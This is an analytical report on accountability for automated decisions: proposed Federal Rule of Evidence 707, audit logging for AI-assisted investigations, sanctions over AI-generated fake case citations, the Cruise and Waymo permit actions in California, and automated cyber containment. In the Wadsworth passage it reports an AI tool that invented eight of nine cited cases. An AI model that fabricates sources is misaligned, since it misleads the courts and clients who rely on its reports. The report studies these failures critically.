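| The opinion rests on sufficient facts or data | She examined all the accounts, not a selection | The input was complete, and the training data included similar businesses |
| It comes from reliable principles and methods | Other accountants use and test her method | Tests show how often the software flags honest payments |
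| It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case | She allowed for the company's unusual payment dates | The tests covered companies with similar payment dates |

Passing these tests only allows the accountant to testify, and the other side can then ask her what she left out. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, lawyers for the victims discovered that an expert for the manufacturer 3M had told an AI tool to "Show how 3M is 0% at fault", according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). They could question him about that instruction because he was a witness.

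### How software output gets in without an expert

Rule 702 applies if a testifying expert relies on AI. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that it does not clearly apply if a party submits the output directly or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". The ban on hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, probably doesn't apply either, because its purpose is to make the speaker available for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

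That leaves the rules on authentication, which require a party to show that an item is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a system's output with evidence that the system produces an accurate result, but the evidence only has to be enough for a jury to reasonably find that it does. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can replace a witness's testimony.

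In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and traced it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had earlier mailed one to her brother as a test and it had arrived. A federal appeals court accepted this as sufficient authentication. In a memo published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, objected that such a foundation is enough only because the authentication standard is so low. But the case is a weak argument for requiring an expert, because her test was sensible evidence and an AirTag reports a location, which is easier to check than an opinion.

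*United States v. Gogic*, a drug trafficking case in New York, shows the gap more clearly. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from Sky ECC, an encrypted messaging service. Defence experts argued that someone had modified the data several times and had probably used AI to create the spreadsheets. The prosecution's only evidence about how the spreadsheets were produced was a certificate stating in general terms that the files came from a storage device holding data collected by European police. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of accuracy. Capra noted that the judge had arguably used a rule about authenticity to answer a question about reliability. He thought it risky to rely on the mild authentication standards for that purpose, since another judge might accept the certificate.

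Courts are stricter when an expert does testify. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a Delaware federal court excluded a damages calculation partly because the expert could not explain how a commercial tool had scored the patents. Under current law, a party that cannot explain a tool's score might therefore do better to offer it without expert testimony.

### The published text and the objections to it

Uslaner (2026) quotes the two-sentence published rule in full. The rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it as testimony. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements in the table. The rule exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments" but did not define the phrase. A thermometer would presumably qualify, but a device that uses software to estimate blood alcohol from breath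 might not.

The committee voted eight to one to publish the draft, without presuming that it should become law, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026 (*Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2025). Furman counted 59 written comments by the deadline, of which three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

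Some opponents considered the rule redundant. The American Bar Association argued that the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Department of Justice told the committee that it preferred no Rule 707, because judges can already demand an expert and the problem has not yet appeared in court. Written testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) quoted a commentary's view that lawyers would be unlikely to risk offering AI output without an expert.

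Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, disagreed, telling the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the department's prosecutors would have to meet the new requirements and Owens's clients would benefit from them. *Gogic* partly supports Owens, although the judge handled the issue without Rule 707.

A broader group of critics, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market advocacy group, complained that "machine-generated" also covers technology that isn't AI. Read literally, the term could cover an email. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. She and Owens illustrated the difference with Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy of the messages may need no expert, but software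 that analyses them and identifies the owner's key contact is doing an expert's work.

The foundation also argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, and other critics feared that it would invite parties to dispense with experts. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, because Rule 707 would add a test where none clearly applies now, but the critics may still be right about how lawyers would behave. The law firm Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* told white-collar defendants that the rule would give them a "defined pathway" for submitting an AI-driven accounting report. Steptoe defends such clients and so has a reason to promote the idea, but its article suggests that some lawyers would treat the rule as an invitation.

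### The revised draft and the pause

On 7 May 2026 the committee considered three revised versions and preferred the middle one, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain to the judge how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The new draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exception for simple instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. It also exempts facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

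Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should in most cases exclude the output of systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show that it rarely errs. That seems a sensible compromise if the system was tested on cases like the one at hand.

Under this version, the expert must persuade the judge but need not appear before the jury. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, therefore asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can properly test the evidence at trial. The note's answer is that the other side can bring its own data and experts, and that the judge can warn jurors not to assume a machine is right. A wealthy company can afford an expert more easily than most criminal defendants can.

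The committee did not publish the new draft for comment. It agreed unanimously to discuss the draft with AI experts and trial lawyers at a small conference during its autumn meeting, scheduled for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. In September its parent body, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), listed Rule 707 only as a matter under continued consideration. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. Even if they revive the proposal, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years. Until then, federal judges have to work with the existing rules.

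### Records that an investigation needs

The draft note would have judges ask what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A company that uses AI to investigate a data breach or an employee's misconduct has to answer the same questions long before any trial. Regulators, insurers and the accused employee may want to know how the company reached its conclusion.

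Suppose a company's software reads 400,000 emails and concludes that a sales manager leaked prices to a competitor. To defend dismissing the manager, the company needs four kinds of record:

- **Inputs.** Which mailboxes and dates the software searched, and the instructions it received. If the company left out the manager's boss, the real source of the leak may be missing.
- **Version and settings.** The model, rules and thresholds in force on the day of the search, since a later version may give a different answer.
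- **Discarded results.** The emails that the software scored as irrelevant, which may include an innocent explanation.
- **Acceptance.** Who adopted the conclusion, what that person read first and whether they had the authority to reject it.

Generative AI makes the first two harder to rely on. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert in a New York dispute over a trust had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his damages calculation. He could not recall what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. When the court asked Copilot the same question more than once, it got a different figure each time. An investigator who uses such a tool should save its answers as well as the prompts, because running the prompts again may not reproduce the answers.

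Complete logs are expensive to store and can contain personal data the company would rather not keep. They may also help its opponents, as the ChatGPT prompts did in the humanities grants case. Rewald and Simon, whose article Capra's memo reproduces in part, propose an "explainable-enough" standard, under which the audit trail would have to be as reproducible as the technology allows. A company might apply this by keeping one line about every discarded alert and the full data only for serious or borderline alerts.

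### An alert that nobody saw

In a hypothetical example, a retailer keeps details of 12,000 current customers in one database and 48,000 former customers in an archive. Its security software scores suspicious events from 0 to 100. A filter then deducts points for activity that looks routine, and analysts see only alerts that still score 60 or more.

| When | What happens | Score after filtering | What the retailer records |
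|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:10 | An intruder logs in to the current database | 78 | The alert, and the analyst's decision to block the account |
| Monday, 02:25 | The intruder copies the archive | 82 − 25 = 57 | Nothing |
| Thursday | An AI tool summarises the recorded alerts and finds that only the current database was affected | – | The summary, and a manager's approval |
| The next week | The retailer notifies 12,000 customers | – | The letters |
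| Two months later | The archive appears for sale online | – | – |

The filter deducted 25 points because backups usually run at that hour and also move large amounts of data. By the time the archive appears for sale, the retailer has deleted the underlying network records under its normal 30-day policy.

Former customers sue, and their lawyers ask whether the software detected the copying and why nobody responded. The analyst can testify about the login but never saw the second alert. The engineer who built the filter can explain that it normally deducts 25 points during backups, but can't testify that it did so that night. The manager can say only that she trusted the summary. No one at the retailer remembers this decision, whereas Michael Wigley of HSBC could fill the gaps in his paperwork from memory.

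Running the software again may make matters worse if its settings have changed. Suppose the retailer has since reduced the deduction for backups from 25 points to 10. The new version would score the copying at 72 and show it to an analyst, which could make it look as if someone had ignored an alert. Only the old version, applied to the original data, would produce the 57.

One log line would have been enough to explain the failure if it had included the time, the affected system, the original score, the deduction and its reason, the threshold and the filter version. The decision would still have been wrong, but the retailer could have shown that it followed from a rule with a plausible purpose and named the person who approved that rule. The investigators could also have found the archive in the log on Thursday.

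A missing log does not necessarily lead to a penalty. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets courts act when a party loses electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit, and allows the harshest measures only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of that information. Information the retailer never recorded is usually not "lost" in this sense, so the retailer may avoid a penalty but still have no evidence to defend itself.

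### From a wrong finding to wrong notices

The retailer's letters were accurate about the 12,000 people who received them. The other 48,000 got no letter, so they didn't know to change a reused password or watch for fraud. If the retailer also told a regulator that its archive was safe, it now has to correct that statement and explain why it made it. Telling 60,000 people about a breach that affected only 12,000 would do less harm, but it would still cause needless worry and expense.

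Deadlines make such errors more likely. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. EU regulators treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A suppressed alert makes that moment harder to determine. The retailer could argue that it did not know about the archive because no person there knew, while a regulator could reply that the company chose to let software control what its staff would learn.

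The GDPR lets a company provide information in stages, so the retailer could have used its first notice to report the intrusion into the current database and say that it was still checking the archive. To check the archive properly, someone had to look beyond the recorded alerts, for example at the network traffic records before they were deleted. Neither the AI tool nor a manager who read only its summary could find an event that the filter had removed from the tool's input.

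Hiring lawyers to run the investigation may not keep its findings confidential. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give claimants a security firm's report on the bank's data breach, although the bank had commissioned the report through its lawyers. The court was not convinced that the report would have been different without the prospect of a lawsuit. A company should therefore expect an opponent to read whatever its AI tool wrote about a breach, including early conclusions that later proved wrong.

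### Duties that come with a signature

Some steps in a federal lawsuit require a person to take responsibility, whatever software did the work. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign a company's response to a document request, or the company itself to sign if it has no lawyer. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the signer believes the response complies with the rules and serves no improper purpose. For certain disclosures required without a request, it also certifies that they are complete and correct. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the signer, the client or both.

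The lawyer can check the software's work by reading a random sample instead of every document. Suppose the software sorts a company's files and marks 20,000 documents as relevant and 500,000 as irrelevant. The lawyer reads 1,500 of the 500,000, chosen at random, and finds that 15 of them, or 1%, are relevant. At that rate, the software missed about 5,000 relevant documents, with a plausible range of roughly 3,000 to 8,000. If the 20,000 documents marked relevant are all relevant, the software found about 80% of the relevant documents (20,000 out of 25,000).

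Whether 80% is good enough depends on the case and on what the missed documents contain. If the 15 in the sample are duplicates or trivial, the lawyer may reasonably sign, but if one of them is a confession, the software needs further checking. Either way, the sample gives the lawyer evidence of an inquiry into how the software performed, instead of only the supplier's assurance.

Rule 11 imposes a similar duty for most other court filings. By signing, a lawyer certifies that, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, they believe the legal arguments have a proper basis and the factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. Courts may impose sanctions for violations, but a party requesting them must usually first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

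In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawsuit over a hoverboard that allegedly caught fire, three lawyers signed a filing that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One of the lawyers had used his firm's AI tool to add case law to the draft without checking the results. A federal judge in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each for allowing their signatures on a filing they had not read. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026) reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia warned in June 2026 that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions.

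In Porcha Woodruff's case, a magistrate's approval protected the detective who had relied on a face match. Under Rule 11, however, signing a filing exposes the signer to penalties, so each additional signer in *Wadsworth* was another person the judge could fine. Rule 11 covers only what lawyers file in court. If the retailer's manager approves an AI summary without checking it, neither rule applies to her unless the company later repeats the summary in a lawsuit and a lawyer has to sign it.

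## Driverless cars: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

A driverless taxi's decisions to brake, change lanes and pull over are fully automated, and nobody could approve them in time. Two companies have lost permission to make some or all of these decisions in California. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lost its driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the state accused the company of omitting the dragging from its account. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, lost access to the state's freeways in November 2026 because its cars kept driving into roadworks, although nobody was hurt.

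### The collision in San Francisco

At about 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crossing in central San Francisco against a red light. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car also hit her. The Nissan's driver fled, and police later judged that driver most at fault. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed these events for Cruise and GM in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

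Cruise considered its car's first impact unavoidable. When it released the report, Cruise explained that the software had then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. It moved forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, but it is dangerous when the software has lost track of a person. Most human drivers would have stopped and looked, though the Nissan's driver did not.

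### What Cruise knew and what it told others

Cruise's staff learned about the dragging within hours.

| Time on 3 October | What staff had | What Cruise told others |
|---|---|---|
| 12.16 to 12.53 am | A 14-second video that did not show the dragging | A press release that did not mention it; staff also drafted a note for reporters that the car had stopped immediately |
| 3.45 am | A director's message to colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it | Nothing new |
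| 6.28 am | A link to the full 45-second video | Nothing new |
| Later that day | Knowledge of the dragging among more than 100 employees | Briefings for regulators that relied on the video |

The full video had been ready since 2.14 am, but Cruise's system notified staff only after it had processed all the car's other data.

Cruise's executives were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident, and they wanted everyone to know about the Nissan's role. They planned to play the full video, without commentary, in briefings for the mayor's office, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Nobody mentioned the dragging in these briefings. In three of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video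 properly, and investigators could not establish which version the DMV saw.

Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport agencies. Those disclosures are hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. But Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it had not interviewed the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report, which went to NHTSA, had omitted the dragging.

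### Why Cruise lost its permits

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 after finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" by Cruise's leaders, but the firm's review excluded the safety of the cars, so it could not assess that reason for the suspension.

Cruise's incomplete account of the incident probably did more to end its permits than the car's error did. Cruise could correct the software, and did so in November through a recall of 950 cars, but it could not restore the DMV's trust with an update. The timing of the DMV's decision does not show which mattered more. The DMV let Cruise keep driving for three weeks and acted after another agency told it about the dragging, but it learned of the car's error and the company's omission together. It also had earlier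 safety concerns, and had asked Cruise in August to halve its fleet after other incidents. Even with full disclosure, Cruise might have lost its permits for a while because its car had dragged someone 20 feet.

Cruise's fines were small, about $2.1 million in all. In January 2024 it faced a possible penalty of $1.5 million before the California Public Utilities Commission over the alleged cover-up and offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). It eventually paid $112,500 in that case. Cruise also paid NHTSA $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. Press reports put its settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million.

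Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff the next month. It later returned to a few cities with people at the wheel, but it never resumed its driverless taxi service. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise's robotaxis when it stopped funding them in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

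### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a freeway lane. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. All seven Bay Area cars ran the same software, so they shared the flaw.

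Waymo stopped freeway rides and said it expected to resume them soon, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It also recalled 3,871 cars. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so the recall meant installing new software, which it finished doing by 29 June. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

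The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The three entries on 9 November were probably into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car met highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It moved onto the shoulder to pass them, and an officer blocked it. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) instead dates the Route 101 and Interstate 280 incidents to 5 and 6 November.

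The eleven new entries show that Waymo had not found what was still wrong, either in its tests or in its first months back on the freeway. The June update may have helped even so, because Waymo's cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after earlier restrictions and corrections (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide, although the DMV has no power outside California. Waymo had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued its service on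 city streets.

Two days later Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November Waymo had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways. The second concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. In one collision, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions until something obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November, before filing it.

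NHTSA is also asking whether an earlier fix worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

The DMV treated Waymo more leniently than Cruise. In its published reasons, it cited how Waymo's cars drove and did not accuse the company of hiding anything. Rules adopted in April 2026 also gave it a more precise power to restrict a company's fleet by size, location, speed or weather, so it could bar Waymo from freeways and leave the rest of the service running.

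Waymo's filing also shows who was responsible inside the company. An internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving in April and May, and a Safety Board decided on 8 June to conduct a recall, although nobody decided that a particular car should pass between the cones. If somebody sues over a later freeway crash, the lawyers will want to know who let the cars return to freeways, what tests they had seen and whether those tests included cones like the ones on Route 101.

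### What remote staff can do

Driverless taxi companies employ people who can see a car's camera images remotely. California distinguishes *remote drivers*, who can steer and brake the car, from *remote assistants*, who only give its software information or advice. Under rules adopted by the California DMV, companies that carry the public must meet the same training and qualification requirements for both roles as companies that are still testing.

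Waymo mainly uses assistants. If a car stops at a confusing junction, it can send a request to a person, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. This arrangement works well when the car can wait, but badly when the software makes a mistake without registering any uncertainty. For example, if it does not recognise a construction zone, it will not request help with it.

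The Cruise collision shows the limits of human monitoring. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona received the first report of any accident. According to a Cruise interviewer's notes, one saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either. If the notes are right, a person was on the loop during the accident but had no time to intervene.

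Waymo's June remedy let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a freeway construction zone. They might get it out safely, but only after it had driven among the workers.

### Who answers to the police

Until July 2026, California police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because traffic law applied only to human drivers. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and had nobody to cite, according to AutoSpies.

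Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. Neither the passenger nor a remote assistant is responsible. The notice works more like a report to the DMV than a fine, and the DMV can use a pattern of violations to restrict or suspend the company's permit. Losing access to freeways is a much more serious threat to a company of Waymo's size than a traffic fine.

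Instructions are harder to deliver than tickets. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes several new duties:

- **Calls from the scene.** The company must provide a two-way link to each car and answer police and firefighters within 30 seconds.
- **Closed areas.** Local emergency officials can send the company an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area. It must direct any cars already inside to leave within two minutes.
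- **Manual control.** Emergency crews must have access to a system for overriding the car and moving it themselves.

These duties work better for a taxi that has stopped across a fire hose than for one on a freeway, where a car travelling at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds. The officer on Interstate 280 could not wait for someone to answer and swerved in front of the car instead. At that speed, the software has to recognise patrol cars, cones and hand signals. The DMV wants Waymo to prove that its software can do this before freeways reopen to its driverless cars. Waymo says it is keeping engineers at the wheel while it tests this.

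### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area through June 2026. Waymo found 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than it would expect from human drivers. The last two columns below are calculated from Waymo's rounded figures, so they are approximate. For example, if 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would be expected to have about 1,026.

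| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |

The method compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's count comes from reports that NHTSA requires of companies running automated cars. It includes crashes regardless of fault, even when another driver rear-ends a Waymo car. Waymo publishes the data for others to check, including a benchmark that adjusts for where in each city its cars drive (Waymo, 2025). An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found a similar advantage, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

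Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance does not explain the result. Even if the long-run average for that distance were nine, the reduction would still be about 84%. The comparison may still be off because Waymo chooses where and when to operate, and because the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. However, only a very large error in the estimate would remove the whole advantage.

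The figures are weaker evidence about freeways. In the edition covering miles through December 2025, Waymo compared its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, not freeways. The analysis also counts only crashes, so it leaves out near misses with road workers, and the eleven cars that entered closed lanes in the autumn would not add to the total.

The analysis also does not yet cover enough miles to compare deaths reliably. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three over this distance.

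The DMV and Waymo can therefore both be right. If passengers drive themselves on freeways instead, the ban might cause more injuries than it prevents. But the DMV still has good reason to protect road workers from a known fault until Waymo fixes it, and the ban doesn't affect most of Waymo's service.

### One crash against a safe average

Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before the collision of October 2023 without injuring a pedestrian. That record does not explain why one of them moved with a woman underneath. A safety average helps a regulator decide whether a fleet should be on the road, but a court hearing one injured person's claim has to decide whether the car did something it should not have done or had a defective design. If either is true, the company can't offset the injury against the hundreds of crashes its cars avoided elsewhere.

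A low average crash rate can't establish who was at fault in a crash either, because Waymo's count includes crashes that other people caused. To judge one crash, a court needs to know what the car's sensors recorded, how the software classified it and what a careful driver would have done with the same view.

Waymo made an argument of this kind after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. It said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison addresses the right question much better than the 82% does, but it comes from the company whose car was involved, and it assumes that a careful driver would have been going just as fast outside a school. NHTSA and the National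 Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, have opened inquiries.

In these cases Waymo designed the software, owned the car and ran the service, so nobody has to divide the blame between a developer and a separate deployer. Other road users can still share the blame, as the Nissan's driver did in San Francisco.

### Benavides v. Tesla: a driver who shared the blame

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida between Tesla and the driver, George McGee. McGee was using Autopilot, which assists with steering and speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He had been pressing the accelerator, which prevented Autopilot from braking. When he dropped his phone and reached for it, the car ran through a junction into a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend,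 Dillon Angulo.

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The families replied that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla had also said it could not find the crash data, but an expert working for the families recovered it from the car.

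McGee's inattention reduced Tesla's share of the compensation but did not clear it of liability. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no duty to watch the road, so a company like Waymo usually cannot blame anyone inside the car. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal, so the award may still change.

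## Automated cyber defence: the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

Companies let security software act without approval because an attacker can spread through a network before an analyst has read the first alert. The usual measure of this speed is *breakout time*, the time from an attacker's first access to their move onto a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It reports that attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes.

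CrowdStrike sells automated defence, and its figures cover only the intrusions it observed, so the average for all attacks may differ. But even an attacker who needed several hours could finish overnight at a company whose analysts work only office hours.

Defensive software can also do damage quickly. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many of the world's websites, made a large number of them unreachable. Both companies had automatically released a file to machines around the world without first trying it on a few of them, and no AI decided to shut anything down in either case.

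### Containment that worked

*Containment* means cutting an attacker off so they can't do more harm while staff investigate. Software can do this in three main ways.

| Action | What it stops | What happens if the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine | The machine's connections to the attacker and to other machines | Its user can't work, or everyone who depends on it loses a service |
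| Revoking access | The attacker's use of a stolen account | The account's owner can't log in |
| Blocking traffic | Connections from certain addresses or of a certain kind | Genuine visitors can't reach the site |

At QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, someone opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code. Microsoft, which makes the Defender software QNET uses, published a timeline of the attack. Defender selected isolation 102 seconds after its first alerts and had cut the computer off from the network within 128 seconds of them. No analyst took part, and the attack did not spread.

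The 128 seconds are counted from the first alert, and automatic containment shortens only the response after that point. Microsoft says the file was opened sometime between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had almost an hour before Defender raised an alert.

Microsoft (2026) describes a harder case at a large educational institution, where an attacker had taken over an administrator's account. On the second day, Defender blocked five stolen accounts. The attacker still held others, and on the fifth day used them to send a policy that switched off security software on the institution's computers. Defender then paused new policies on 700 devices. About ten minutes later, the attacker tried to distribute ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, the same way, but this failed on every device. The attacker also sent ransomware directly over the network and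 encrypted a small number of devices. By Microsoft's count, about 97% of the targeted devices were not encrypted.

The blocks on the second day therefore gave the institution three more days but did not end the attack. The later pause also had a drawback, since administrators use the same policies for ordinary work. Microsoft concedes that making such a restriction permanent would break normal operations, so Defender applies it only during an attack.

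Both cases are success stories that Microsoft chose to publish, and they can't show how often Defender contains the wrong machine.

### When acting without review pays

Microsoft says that Defender isolates a device only when its verdicts reach 99% precision, meaning that 99 out of 100 isolations respond to a real attack. Ordinary security alerts are often far less reliable, because attacks are rare among the events the software examines.

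Suppose a company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are real attacks. The software detects 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events.

- Real attacks detected: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False positives: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

If the software isolates a machine after every alert, and each wrong isolation costs £500 in lost work, the mistakes cost about £500,000 a day. Because the benefit comes from only nine attacks, acting without review saves money only if stopping them early saves an average of more than about £55,600 each (£500,000 ÷ 9) compared with waiting for an analyst. A ransomware attack can cost millions, but an analyst might have stopped most of the nine later at little cost.

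Human review also costs money. At ten minutes per alert, 1,009 alerts take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts a day. If an analyst costs £40 an hour, review costs about £6,700 a day, a small fraction of the £500,000. Review is the cheaper option in this example, provided the company can find the analysts and they stay attentive through 111 false alarms for each real attack.

The result changes sharply with the assumptions.

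| Change to the example | Attacks stopped per day | Wrong isolations per day | Saving needed per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | £55,600 |
| The software detects every attack | 10 | 1,000 | £50,000 |
| The false-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | £5,600 |
| Staff can quickly undo an isolation, so a mistake costs £20 | 9 | 1,000 | £2,200 |
| Both a 0.01% rate and £20 mistakes | 9 | 100 | £220 |
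| 99% of isolations are correct | 9 | 0.09 | £5 |

Catching ten attacks out of ten instead of nine barely changes the required saving, whereas cutting false positives by a factor of ten cuts it by the same factor. Easy reversal lowers it even more, but only where a short interruption costs little. Twenty pounds might cover an office worker's ten-minute wait, but not a stopped production line.

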